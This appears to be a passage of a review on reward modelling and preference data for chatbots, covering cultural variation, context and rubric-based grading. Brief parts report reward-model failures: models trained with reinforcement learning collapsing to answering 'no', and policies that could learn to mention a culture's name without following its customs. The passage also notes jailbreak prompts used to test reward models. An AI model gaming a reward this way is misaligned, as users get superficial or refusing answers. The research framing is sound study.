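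These results also mean that the RLVER tests can't rule out similar damage. Wang, Ma and colleagues checked that their model could still do mathematics and write code, but Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models could still do mathematics too. To find the damage, a developer has to ask factual questions as an upset user would.

### Signals from the brain and face

Brain and facial signals are another kind of implicit feedback, though the evidence so far comes mainly from games and robots. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) recorded 25 people with a headband that uses infrared light to track blood flow in the front of the brain. Participants watched or controlled a simulated robot arm and two video games, in which the computer player sometimes began to make mistakes. A classifier could partly tell good play from bad using the recordings,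 with an average F1 score of 67%. (F1 combines how many of the bad moments the classifier found with how often it was right when it labelled a moment bad.) The score fell to 46% when the classifier had to distinguish three levels of performance.

The researchers measured reactions to mistakes rather than emotions, and they did not train a player on these signals. The blood-flow signal also lags by five to seven seconds, so someone reading a chatbot's reply could be two sentences further on by the time it registers. Accuracy improved when the classifier had some data from the person it was judging, so each user might need a calibration session. Earlier work used facial expressions and gestures to guide agents, but Santaniello and colleagues note that some of these methods required people to adjust them deliberately, which makes the signal more like pressing a button than reacting spontaneously.

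### Whether emotion scores carry over between cultures

These studies offer very little evidence on whether an emotion score means the same thing for people from different cultures. Arora and colleagues used only English conversations and say that other languages remain an open challenge.

Cultural differences are likely to cause problems for rewards based on emotion. Suppose a mourner comes from a community where people speak calmly to strangers about a death. A classifier trained on more expressive speakers may label the voice as neutral, and the reward would then favour a brisk, businesslike reply. RLVER could go wrong in a similar way, because DeepSeek-V3 decides how each simulated user would react. If a developer added a nationality to each persona, the simulated users would probably behave more differently from one another. They might only be acting out stereotypes, though, and the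 developer could not tell this from the emotion score.

Speech reward scores are not always comparable, even between types of recording. In Lu and colleagues' model, spontaneous conversations from YouTube typically scored around 0.8, while human speech recorded in a studio had a median score of about −0.24, although both were the better option in their pairs. A difference like this does little harm if training only compares replies to the same message. An error that changes the order of the replies is more serious, such as ranking an effusive condolence above a restrained one for a user who would find effusiveness intrusive.

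Developers could look for such errors by testing for measurement invariance. People from several cultures would rate the same kinds of replies in their own languages, and the developer would check whether the automatic score ranks the replies as each group does. Yang and colleagues already compared their judge with three human raters for each reply, so the main extra work would be recruiting raters and recording speakers from more places. The developer would need to check each group separately, because the score could work badly for one group even if the average correlation is good.

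## Cultural differences in preferences

Developers have to decide what the cultural groups are before they can check whether a score works for each one. Researchers who study language models use "culture" to mean at least four things: the country someone lives in, the language they write in, the shared norms of a community, and a person's own values. The appropriate reply can depend on which meaning is used. Suppose a user in India writes in English that their father has died. A model that bases its reply on country might mention religion, while one that bases it on language might reply as it would to someone in Ohio. The user's community may have firm expectations about how a family mourns, and the user may privately reject them.

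*CommunityBench* (2026), a test of how well models represent communities, includes separate tasks for picking the answer a community would prefer and predicting how preferences vary within it. A model could do well on the first task and still assume that every member has the community's typical preferences.

Even when preferences differ between two countries, knowing someone's country may not help much in choosing a reply. Suppose 55% of people in one country and 45% in another prefer a religious condolence to a secular one. A large survey would easily detect this difference, but a chatbot that chose its reply by country would still be wrong for 45% of users, compared with 50% if it chose at random. If the countries are the same size, country accounts for only 1% of the variation in what people want. A country's average preference can also be misleading. If half of the population wants a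 religious reply and half wants a secular one, the average suggests a compromise that neither half wants.

### Who gives the feedback

Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in a paper subtitled *Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?*, argue that the make-up of the group giving feedback shapes the model. They draw on the idea from philosophy of science that people's social position affects what they notice and take for granted. A group with similar backgrounds will therefore share blind spots, and comparing different viewpoints helps to expose them. They give the example of primatology, where researchers long emphasised the role of males in shaping social hierarchies, a bias that became apparent only when more women entered the field. Similarly, annotators who share an assumption will reward answers that contain it without noticing a problem.

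OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to provide human feedback for InstructGPT. In a voluntary survey of the contractors, 22% of respondents were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About 89% had a university degree, and none were over 64. Judging by the percentages, only about 19 people replied. The respondents were not mainly Western, but they were young and highly educated.

Nationality may have mattered less than how OpenAI chose and instructed its contractors. It selected them partly because they agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better. It then gave them detailed instructions, which at first put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. A Bangladeshi annotator who passes this screening and follows the instructions may mostly record OpenAI's priorities.

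Barman and colleagues want developers to be open about whom their annotators represent, and to let diverse panels write the instructions and monitor the process. They also call for feedback formats that preserve disagreement and reward models that use differences in values as information. They would still exclude some values, such as racist and sexist ones, and suggest the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a boundary. They admit it is hard to say which kinds of diversity matter most, and a panel representing the whole world is hardly possible.

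The argument is plausible, but it rests on analogies and scattered examples. Researchers could test it by training the same model on feedback from different groups and comparing the results. Developers would also have to decide what the annotators' feedback is for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that they often leave this unclear, although it affects who counts as a qualified annotator. If the feedback is evidence about Thai etiquette, a few people who know Thailand well may be enough. If it is meant to give Thai users a say, developers need a sample of those users, including those who don't care about etiquette.

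### What 15,000 people chose

The Meta-led study by Zhang and colleagues measured how much preferences vary, both between countries and within them. The researchers began with an exploratory study of about 200 people in each of five countries, who judged prepared answers and also wrote the answers they would have liked. Two dimensions of values stood out. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had identified both in the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of attitudes:

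- **Traditional or secular-rational.** Traditional values emphasise religion, family ties and respect for authority. Secular-rational values emphasise reason and individual choice.
- **Survival or self-expression.** Survival values emphasise economic and physical security. Self-expression values emphasise autonomy, tolerance and taking part in decisions.

For the main study, the polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each national sample matched the population on age, gender, education and region. The researchers prepared 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom" and a request for a funny wedding toast to a groom the user once dated. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the answers. For each prompt, the researchers selected two answers from opposite ends of a value dimension and one balanced answer, then added Llama's default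 answer. The answers varied along one of the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions for 70% of the prompts, and in individualism or views on gender roles for the rest.

Each participant chose their favourite answer to 20 of the prompts. The researchers scored a choice as 1 if the answer was secular-rational or self-expressive, 0.5 if it was balanced, and 0 if it was traditional or survival-oriented. They then averaged each person's scores on each dimension.

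The scores were distributed very similarly in all five countries, centring on "balanced" with substantial numbers of people on each side of both dimensions. Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions are well known for separating countries, but here they explained little of the difference between the five countries. The researchers suspect this is because the World Values Survey covers God, abortion and national pride, while the prompts were requests for help with things like writing and travel.

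This is good evidence against using a national survey to predict which chatbot answers people will like. However, countries might have differed more on prompts about mourning, marriage or caring for parents.

The differences between individuals are harder to interpret. The main analysis leaves out every choice of Llama's default answer, which made up 61% of choices in the United States and 35% in India. An American participant saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions, so if these were evenly split, the person's score on each dimension comes from only about three choices. Someone who picked at random among the other three answers would typically score about 0.25 away from the middle of the scale, so part of the spread between individuals is noise. The study shows that many people sometimes choose traditional answers, but it is weaker evidence that they do so consistently.

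### What 21 models wrote

Zhang and colleagues also gave the prompts to 21 language models from early 2025 or earlier, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. Each model answered every prompt 20 times. GPT-4o then labeled each answer as more or less secular-rational, or more or less self-expressive, than the balanced answer people had seen. Its labels matched the researchers' labels 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the language and dimension.

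In English, nearly all the models scored on the secular-rational side of one dimension and the self-expressive side of the other. The researchers call this an algorithmic monoculture, meaning that many different models produce much the same result. They found that the models' English answers matched only 41% of human preference scores. They counted a person as a match if, on both dimensions, the person scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model. The other 59% had chosen answers that were more traditional or more survival-oriented than those of every model.

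This does not mean that 59% of people dislike what models write. Participants could choose Llama's default answer, and they did so much more often than the 25% expected by chance:

| Country | Share of choices that went to Llama's default answer |
|---|---|
| United States | 61% |
| Italy | 53% |
| France | 51% |
| Brazil | 45% |
| India | 35% |

The researchers left these choices out because the default answer was usually secular-rational or self-expressive, so including it gave people two options at one end of the scale and one at the other. But leaving them out removes the evidence that many people were happy with the default. When the researchers put these choices back, people's scores moved towards self-expression but remained balanced between traditional and secular-rational values. India's low figure suggests a difference between countries that the value scores do not capture.

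The scoring may also make the models look more extreme than they are. GPT-4o almost always had to place a model's answer on one side of the balanced answer, so a slightly secular answer counted as fully secular. The direction of the result is therefore more reliable than the exact percentage.

The models' values varied somewhat by language. They leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, while in Hindi some of them moved towards traditional and survival values. When asked in English to introduce a paper on the importance of Wikipedia, Llama 3.1 8B praised its inclusivity and its role in civic engagement. In Hindi, the same model stressed that Wikipedia is free and saves time. A Hindi speaker who writes to a chatbot in English may therefore get a reply that reflects different values from a reply in Hindi.

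### Preferences that no answer expresses

If models all write similar answers, annotators cannot reveal a preference for anything else. The Bradley-Terry model shows why. Suppose an annotator's reward for a condolence message y is

r(y) = w·v(y) + u(y)

Here v(y) is 1 if the message is religious and 0 if it is secular, w is how much the annotator values religious content, and u(y) covers everything else about the message. The chance of choosing y over y′ is then

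σ(w·[v(y) − v(y′)] + u(y) − u(y′))

If both messages are secular, v(y) and v(y′) are both 0 and w has no effect on the choice. A devout annotator and an atheist who agree about everything else will then make the same choices, so the reward model will learn nothing about how they differ, even with more devout annotators.

Developers usually produce the options by having a model answer the same prompt several times independently. If the model writes a religious reply 4% of the time, the chance of getting at least one in a set of four is 1 − 0.96⁴, or about 15%. Zhang and colleagues found a traditional answer in about 15% of sets of four, averaged across models, and an answer expressing survival values in 30%. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, did not reliably produce a wider range of values. When the researchers asked GPT-4o "I'm procrastinating,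 can we chat?" four times, every reply began "Of course!" and most asked what was on the user's mind.

Their remedy is to have one model write all four answers in a single response, with the instruction to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." Each answer is then conditioned on the earlier ones, so the model can make it different. The researchers call this negatively correlated sampling, because one type of answer makes another of the same type less likely. The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented one rose from 30% to 53%, even though the instruction named neither. GPT-4o's replies to the procrastinating user also became more varied. It offered to talk through the task in one, suggested working on it for just five minutes in another, and said in a third that slowing down for a conversation was valuable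 in itself.

Developers could easily make this change now, but 40% of the sets still had no traditional answer. The traditional answers the model does produce may also caricature traditional values. If the only religious reply is clumsy, a religious annotator may choose a better-written secular one.

### Training on more varied answers

The researchers used prompts from PRISM to test whether variety matters for training. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes 1,500 English-speaking participants from many countries, with samples from Britain and the United States that match the census. They talked to chatbots about values and controversial subjects and rated the answers by their own standards, without guidelines. Each rating is linked to the rater's profile. If diverse annotators were enough, PRISM should be a good source for learning different values.

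Zhang and colleagues made three versions of the dataset with the same prompts but different answers. GPT-4o took the place of the annotators and always chose the answer that best expressed one value, such as tradition. The researchers trained two Llama models on its choices, and GPT-4o then compared the trained models' answers with those of the original models. A win rate of 50% means that training had no effect on the value. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B with direct preference optimization:

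| Value the training aimed for | Independent answers from one model | PRISM's original answers from 21 models | Diverse answers from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Using 21 models helped much less than asking one model for diverse answers. The researchers repeated the test with other training methods and the larger Llama, for 32 combinations in all. Diverse answers gave the best result in 31 of them. The exception was steering the small Llama towards survival values with examples in the prompt. The gains were smallest when they trained the larger Llama to be more secular-rational, with win rates of 55% to 64%.

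The reinforcement learning results are less clear-cut. Some models collapsed during training and answered "no" to almost everything, so the researchers often used a stronger KL penalty with the less varied answers, which also held those models closer to their starting point. The comparison in the table avoids this problem because it uses the same penalty throughout.

The experiment is strong evidence that standard answer sets hide preferences. GPT-4o pursued a single goal in every annotation, but its choices still had little effect when the answers were too similar. The experiment is weaker evidence for the remedy, because GPT-4o both supplied the preferences and judged the results. The researchers did not ask people with traditional values whether they preferred the trained model. They acknowledge that the positive result is weaker than the negative one, and that they tested only two dimensions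 of values.

### The Community Alignment dataset

The researchers then used diverse answers to collect Community Alignment, a large dataset from real people. In the first turn of each conversation, annotators chose among three diverse answers and Llama's default one. In later turns, they wrote their own messages and chose among four diverse answers.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
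| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per annotator | 19 | 67 |
| Prompts with at least 10 annotators | None | 2,582 |

The last two rows matter most for separating the different meanings of culture. A developer can see how much people from one country disagree when ten of them judge the same answers, and can begin to tell a person's lasting preference from a random choice when that person makes 67 comparisons.

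The annotators are less representative than the people in the YouGov survey. They all needed some English to read the instructions and explain their choices. Men made up 69% of the full Indian sample. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that some needed help by video call. The researchers made a subset of 2,215 people who roughly match their countries' populations in age, gender and ethnicity. They could not balance education, and they warn against treating the subset as fully representative.

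The shared prompts also avoid some of the subjects on which cultures might differ most. The researchers told the model that drafted them to leave out mental and emotional health, physical health and politics, so the prompts that many people judged are unlikely to include a message from a grieving user. Annotators could raise such subjects in their own prompts, and the instructions invited them to discuss religion, family or politics. But those prompts varied from person to person, which makes the annotators' choices harder to compare.

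*PLURAL* (2026), which introduces a newer dataset of values from several countries, applies this distinction. It criticises PRISM for lacking value diversity and leaning strongly towards Western countries, and uses Community Alignment as a baseline for India and Brazil. For this comparison, the researchers kept only the prompts that annotators had written themselves, because the others may not clearly reflect anyone's values. That left 53,988 examples for India and 32,648 for Brazil, compared with about 18,000 for each country in PLURAL.

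### Testing reward models on cultural knowledge

The Meta researchers recorded what people chose without deciding which answer was right for a country. Other researchers have tried to build reward models that judge whether an answer fits a culture, which requires correct answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), based mainly at the Harbin Institute of Technology in China, introduced a benchmark called CARB in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*.

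CARB covers ten cultures and identifies each by a language: Arabic, Chinese, English, German, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Spanish, Thai and Vietnamese. Its 8,576 items fall into four areas. Questions about everyday customs come from reference works on different cultures, those about values from the World Values Survey, and those about safety from collections of toxic text. The language questions are about idioms. GPT-4o turned the material on customs into questions and translated English prompts into the other languages, and three people then corrected its output.

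The researchers produced the correct answer by giving a strong language model the question and a reference text about the relevant culture, and the wrong answers by giving models a reference that did not match. For example, a question about what to bring to a Japanese funeral might come with three wrong answers based on customs from elsewhere. The reward model has to pick the correct answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. Three annotators checked 200 items for each culture, with more than 80% agreement.

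Alibaba's Qwen3-235B performed best, averaging 76.5%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with 75.9%. Both are general language models that the researchers used as graders. The best conventional reward model scored 73.0%. Safety was the easiest area and values the hardest.

Qwen3 scored 83.4% in German but 71.5% in English and 69.9% in Arabic. It is unlikely to know German customs better than American ones, so these differences probably depend partly on how hard each language's items are. A score for a language also combines very different places. People speak Spanish in more than 20 countries, and a speaker in Bolivia may share few customs with one in Madrid.

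Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained the same language model with 17 different reward models and tested the resulting models on cultural tasks. The reward models' CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in performance, while their scores on a translated general benchmark explained less than 10%. A developer could therefore use CARB to choose a reward model before training, although this evidence depends partly on GPT-4o, which graded some of the cultural tasks.

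The researchers also tested what affected the reward models' scores. They took 300 items on Arabic, Chinese and Spanish customs and edited the answers. Some edits changed the custom itself, while others only removed the name of the culture, rephrased the sentence or switched the language. The best reward models' scores changed most when the custom changed. Weaker models were more sensitive to the superficial edits, so training a policy against these models could teach it to mention a culture's name without getting its customs right.

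As a remedy, the researchers trained graders to write out cultural criteria before choosing an answer. The grader received a reward for the right choice, plus a bonus if its criteria made that choice more probable. On the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB, the accuracy of a grader with 7 billion parameters rose from 62.6% to 78.8%. Most of this gain probably came from the training data, because an existing method reached 75.5% with comparable training. The criteria and the new reward would then account for the remaining gain of about 3 points.

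### Norms in everyday situations

Knowing a custom is different from acting on it when nobody has mentioned it. Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *CRISP*, published in September, built a reward model for such situations. They started with 1,636 norms from three existing benchmarks and used language models to turn them into stories from 19 cultures:

1. GPT-5.5 invented up to three settings in which a norm would matter, such as a family dinner or a farewell at work.
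2. A language model wrote a short story for each setting, with a practical question about what the main character should do. The story was not supposed to state the norm.
3. GPT-5.5 tried to answer the question and work out the norm from the story. In a separate role, with the norm in view, it checked the attempt.
4. If the attempt failed or the story gave the norm away, GPT-5.5 tried again or rewrote the story. The researchers discarded stories that still failed after five rounds.

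The researchers kept 222 questions as a test set called NormCompass. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, was shown the norm and scored answers on a scale of 1 to 5. It also scored the training answers, and the researchers turned those scores into preference pairs, which they used to train two small reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss.

They then had each reward model pick the best of 16 answers to each question in two benchmarks, NormCompass and CultureForest. Some of the same researchers had built CultureForest earlier.

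| How the answer was chosen | NormCompass (1 to 5) | CultureForest (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.60 | 56.9 |
| General reward model, 27 billion parameters (QRM) | 3.80 | 56.2 |
| General reward model, 70 billion parameters (INF-ORM) | 3.83 | 55.4 |
| CRISP, 0.6 billion parameters | 3.87 | 58.9 |
| CRISP, 4 billion parameters | 3.92 | 60.2 |

The improvements are modest, but the small CRISP models beat general ones many times their size. On CultureForest, all seven general reward models in the comparison did worse than chance, which suggests that the qualities they reward can conflict with cultural norms.

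The conflict was much larger after reinforcement learning. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B with a general reward model, its NormCompass score rose from 3.27 to 3.52, but its CultureForest score fell from 56.2 to 24.0. With CRISP, the scores rose to 3.69 and 57.6. They rose further, to 3.86 and 60.3, when a second model also rewarded explanations that drew on the right norm. The larger Qwen3-8B also improved on NormCompass, but its CultureForest score hardly changed with CRISP alone.

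An example set in Germany shows what CRISP adds. Colleagues give someone a present at a workplace farewell. The dataset's norm is to open it right away. One answer recommends this, and another suggests thanking everyone warmly and opening the present later in private. General reward models preferred the second answer, which is polite but breaks the norm, while CRISP preferred the first.

### When people disagree about the norm

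Some Germans would surely rather open a present at home. Yuan and colleagues took the norm from an earlier benchmark and did not ask people in Germany whether they follow it. They had two people score 100 answers, and GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other (0.73 and 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the two people could also see the norm, so their agreement with GPT-5.6 Sol shows that it can tell whether an answer follows a stated norm, but not that the norm is accurate or widely shared.

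As in RLVER, the same model, here GPT-5.6 Sol, supplied the training signal and scored the main test, so its errors about a culture would be hard to detect. CultureForest is a better check because it uses a different judge, and picking the best answer raised scores there by about 3 points out of 100. CultureForest also measures agreement with listed norms.

CARB has a similar problem with values. Its questions come from a survey of national opinion, so a country's majority view can count as correct and a minority view as wrong. The Meta study suggests caution here, because people in the same country often chose answers with different values, and the dimensions that separate countries in the World Values Survey hardly separated them in people's choices of chatbot answers. A model trained to give each country its majority's answer could become worse for everyone else there, including migrants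 and religious minorities. Yuan and colleagues warn against using their data to stereotype people or to guess how someone will behave from their cultural identity.

Translation introduces another bias, because a translated English question keeps its assumptions about what is worth asking. The Meta researchers used professional translators and dropped prompts that made no sense elsewhere, such as how to get a good score on the SAT, an American college entrance exam. GPT-4o translated much of CARB, and people corrected the results. Such corrections can remove errors, but they cannot add the questions a Thai or Vietnamese writer would have started with. Even a correct translation may lack measurement invariance, so a difference between countries could come from the wording or from how effusive the same reply sounds in each language.

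Cultural reward models can still be useful despite these objections. A traveller who asks how to behave at a Japanese funeral wants to know the usual custom, even if some Japanese people ignore it. CARB and CRISP are valuable tests for such questions, and a developer could improve them by having local people judge the answers without seeing the norm. If 60% would open the present and 40% would wait, the developer should record both figures, however they are later combined.

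The case is weaker when the user wants a reply for themselves. CRISP's reward model receives the name of the culture with every question, but a mourner rarely mentions theirs. A chatbot would have to guess it from their name, language or location, and then guess whether they follow its customs. It could avoid both guesses by responding to what the person has said about the death and their family, or by asking whether they would like to observe any traditions.

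## Requirements that depend on the context

The context of a request consists of the facts that can change which answer is better. A mourner's culture is one such fact. Others include the task, the setting, the user's purpose, the earlier conversation and the rules of the operator (the company that built a product on the model).

Suppose a user writes, "My father died last night and I'm due at work tomorrow." A good reply from a bereavement service invites them to talk, while one from their employer's internal assistant explains how to take leave and probably shouldn't encourage them to share private feelings in a system their employer can read.

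If annotators see only the message, two who share values may still disagree because one imagines a bereavement service and the other an office. A developer can find out whether context or values caused the disagreement by giving both annotators the same facts and asking again. If they now agree, the cause was context, and a model that knows the setting can satisfy both. If one still thinks that a workplace assistant should never discuss feelings, they differ in their values, and more facts about the user will not help.

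### How often the facts are missing

In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) examined 3,580 queries from five datasets used to compare language models. GPT-4o classed 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as missing essential information, with some queries in more than one class. The best answer to one of their examples, "Is coffee good for you?", depends on whether the user has high blood pressure.

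To test whether context changes people's judgements, one study used language models to write follow-up questions with answers, such as "Do you have hypertension?" and "Yes". Three people then judged each pair of responses, either with or without this context. When only the judges saw the context and the responses stayed the same, the share of judgements that matched the majority rose by 3 to 5 percentage points, but none of these increases was statistically significant. When language models were the judges, agreement rose by 8 to 11 points, and all of those increases were significant.

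The human result is weak evidence that imagined users cause disagreement. Three people choosing between two answers at random would match the majority 75% of the time, because they would all agree in a quarter of cases and split two to one in the rest. The human judges, who could also declare a tie, matched the majority 66% to 71% of the time without context and 71% to 75% with it, so they agreed little in either case. Those who saw the context also had to check each answer against every follow-up point before choosing, which may have raised agreement by itself.

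Context changed some conclusions. When language models judged the same answers, they preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 53% to 39% without context, but GPT-4o to Gemini by 54% to 46% with it. The human judges favoured Gemini in both cases.

Seeing earlier conversation seems to help annotators too. In *Context Does Matter* (2024), a study of dialogue systems that help people with tasks such as choosing a film, annotators agreed more when they saw more of the preceding dialogue. In a survey of Amazon Mechanical Turk workers cited in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024), more than half wanted more context and over two thirds thought that knowing a task's purpose would help them.

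Context can't explain every disagreement between annotators, however. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorts disagreements by cause. In some cases, annotators disagreed because some assumed that the user was an expert and others assumed that the user was a beginner. Knowing the user's level of expertise would settle these cases. In others, annotators disagreed about the style of a piece of creative writing, and they might still disagree if they knew everything about the person who asked for it.

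### Predicting a spread of scores

Developers can look for missing facts in data they already have. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' choices but is not an input to the reward model. Besides the context of a request, the term covers the annotator's identity, the instructions they followed and their inconsistency.

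Their method predicts a range of possible scores for each answer in place of a single number. In one version, the reward model gives answer y an average score m and a standard deviation s, which measures how widely the score varies. With m′ and s′ for the other answer,

P(y preferred to y′) = Φ((m − m′) / √(s² + s′²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose the average scores of two replies to the mourner are 0.8 apart. If both have a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that 87% of annotators will choose the one with the higher average. If one reply's standard deviation is 1.5, because people love it or hate it depending on the setting they imagine, the prediction falls to 69%. Comparisons of a single pair can't distinguish close averages from a wide spread, so the model has to learn the difference from comparisons with other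 replies.

The same quantities give a measure for a whole dataset:

r² = variance of m across answers / (variance of m across answers + average s²)

A value of 1 means that the prompt and answer explain all the variation in scores, and lower values suggest more hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on an Anthropic dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The value was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data. It fell to 0.53 when they combined the two without labeling which was which, so the method had detected that relevant information was missing.

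They also used the spread to make scoring more cautious. They collected jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers, and paired a harmful answer with a safe one for each. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. A version of their model that spreads probability over a fixed set of scores preferred it 32% of the time when they used its average score. When they used a score near the bottom of each answer's range instead, the rate fell to 13%, with little loss of accuracy on helpfulness (66% against 68%). They did not train a chatbot on these scores.

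Caution makes sense when the worst case is a dangerous answer. It is less useful for the mourner, because a reply that is excellent in one setting and poor in the other would get a low score in both. Training would then favour a bland reply that nobody minds. Finding out which setting the user is in would be better.

A wide spread also doesn't show what caused it. A normal distribution has one peak, so it represents two opposed groups as one broad range of opinion. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) introduces a reward model that can predict several peaks, and the model did this more often for answers with polarised human ratings. But two peaks could still come from annotators imagining two different settings or holding two different sets of values. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines when binary choices can distinguish lasting differences from near-ties that the task forced people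 to break. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that developers read the examples with the widest spread. For many of these, developers would probably have to ask annotators what they had assumed.

### Writing criteria for each prompt

A developer who knows the context can put it into a rubric. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, give the usual scoring formula:

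score = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ) / sum of the positive weights

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and pᵢ is a grader's estimate, from 0 to 1, that the answer meets it. A negative weight marks something to avoid.

A developer might compare two replies to the user whose father died last night. Both offer condolences. The warm reply then invites the user to talk about their father, while the practical one explains how to take leave and offers to draft a message to the user's manager. The weights below are invented.

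| Criterion | Weight for a bereavement service | Weight for a workplace assistant | Warm reply | Practical reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the death kindly | 4 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Invites the user to talk about their father | 4 | −2 | Yes | No |
| Explains how to take leave | 1 | 5 | No | Yes |
| Offers to draft a message to the manager | 1 | 3 | No | Yes |

For the bereavement service, the warm reply scores (4 + 4)/10 = 0.8 and the practical one (4 + 1 + 1)/10 = 0.6. For the workplace assistant, the warm reply scores (2 − 2)/10 = 0 and the practical one (2 + 5 + 3)/10 = 1. The same criteria produce opposite rankings because the weights depend on the setting. If annotators had compared the replies without knowing the setting, and half had imagined the bereavement service and half the workplace assistant, their choices would have split evenly and a reward model would have scored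 the replies the same.

### CoVal: criteria written by the public

Someone has to choose the criteria and weights. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) collected them from about 1,000 people in 19 countries, as part of a wider survey about how the company's models should behave. Each person saw up to 20 invented prompts on subjects where values matter. For each prompt, they ranked four answers and rated six prepared criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also write and rate their own criteria, which nobody else rated.

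Language models then removed criteria that were unclear, contradictory or irrelevant, leaving about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. The researchers released these criteria in two versions. The full version keeps all of them, about 15 per prompt, even where they conflict. For the core version, a language model rewrote each criterion as something to do, merged duplicates and selected up to four highly rated, compatible criteria. People reviewed this process.

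The core score is the share of criteria that an answer meets. In the full version, each criterion has the weight

average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

The formula lets one person with a strong opinion count as much as 16 people with moderate ones. A criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average has a weight of 5 × 2 = 10, the same as a criterion that one person wrote and rated 10.

To test the scores, the researchers used 140 of the prompts and asked 982 people to rank three answers to each of up to 20 of them. One was the answer that the original participants had ranked highest, and the other two were a language model's rewrites of it. Individuals preferred the answer with the higher score a little over 60% of the time. The scores were better at predicting the group's combined ranking, as expected, since one score can't match people who disagree with each other. They matched that ranking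 on 75% of pairs with all fifteen criteria and 76% with only the four core ones, which suggests that most of the detail in the full version adds little to prediction.

On the four original answers, the scores matched the combined ranking on only 61% of pairs (full) and 58% (core), even though these answers varied more in their scores, which should have made them easier to rank. The new test may have produced a better result because the language model had aimed one of its two rewrites at the criteria. The headline figures may therefore overstate how accurate the scores are for ordinary answers.

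The criteria explain more than a ranking would about why people disagreed. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are "too emotional for leadership roles" asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. Some participants wanted the model to state a clear moral objection, and others wanted a neutral tone that did not scold. A ranking would have shown that people preferred different answers, but not that they disagreed about whether to pass judgement. The core version leaves out both criteria and keeps ones about legal risks and sexist stereotypes. Leaving them out makes it easier to use but hides the disagreement, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

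Some of the conflicts may come from missing context. In another prompt, a parent asks for help talking to their child "about our beliefs on being gay" without saying what those beliefs are. Under one core criterion, the answer should affirm same-sex relationships as equally legitimate, which may be the opposite of what the parent believes. The answer from GPT-5-Thinking, one of the models that OpenAI scored, included advice for several kinds of family and questions about the child's age and the parent's beliefs, but none of the four core criteria gives credit for asking.

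Hitzig and colleagues present CoVal mainly as a tool for diagnosing models. They warn that training on the scores could encourage long, checklist-style answers that meet each criterion superficially.

### Rubrics that mislead the grader

Writing criteria by hand is expensive, so developers often have a language model write them. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) tested whether this helps a grader choose the better of two answers. They trained two small models as graders and gave each a rubric written by the model it was based on. Across four benchmarks, average accuracy fell from 55.0% to 52.8% for the grader based on Tulu 3 and rose from 74.7% to 75.6% for the one based on Qwen3.

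These averages hide large effects in both directions. The researchers took 300 difficult examples for which the model had written at least one rubric that GPT-5 rated good and one that it rated bad.

| Rubric | Accuracy of the Tulu 3 grader | Accuracy of the Qwen3 grader |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Chosen at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Bad | 39.6% | 49.3% |

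GPT-5 rated the rubrics partly on how well they distinguished the preferred answer from the rejected one, so good rubrics were bound to help somewhat. It is more worrying that graders followed bad rubrics even when they would have chosen correctly without a rubric.

Kawabata and Sugawara therefore trained a grader to ignore misleading rubrics. For each training example, a model wrote 16 rubrics, and the researchers measured how far each one moved the model's judgement towards or away from the human choice. They trained a rubric writer to prefer the most helpful rubric to the most misleading one. They also trained the grader to label each rubric as helpful or misleading before using it. If the grader labels a rubric as misleading, it judges again without a rubric.

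This raised average accuracy to 58.3% for Tulu 3 and 78.5% for Qwen3. It also limited the damage from bad rubrics. When the share of bad rubrics rose from 10% to 90%, the ordinary Qwen3 grader's accuracy fell from 73% to 52%, while the new grader's fell from 76% to 70%. The method uses about two and a half times as much text per judgement, but the ordinary grader was still less accurate when it used the same amount of text to vote several times. The weaker Tulu 3 grader sometimes rejected useful rubrics, and its accuracy rose to 70.4% with rubrics from a larger model.

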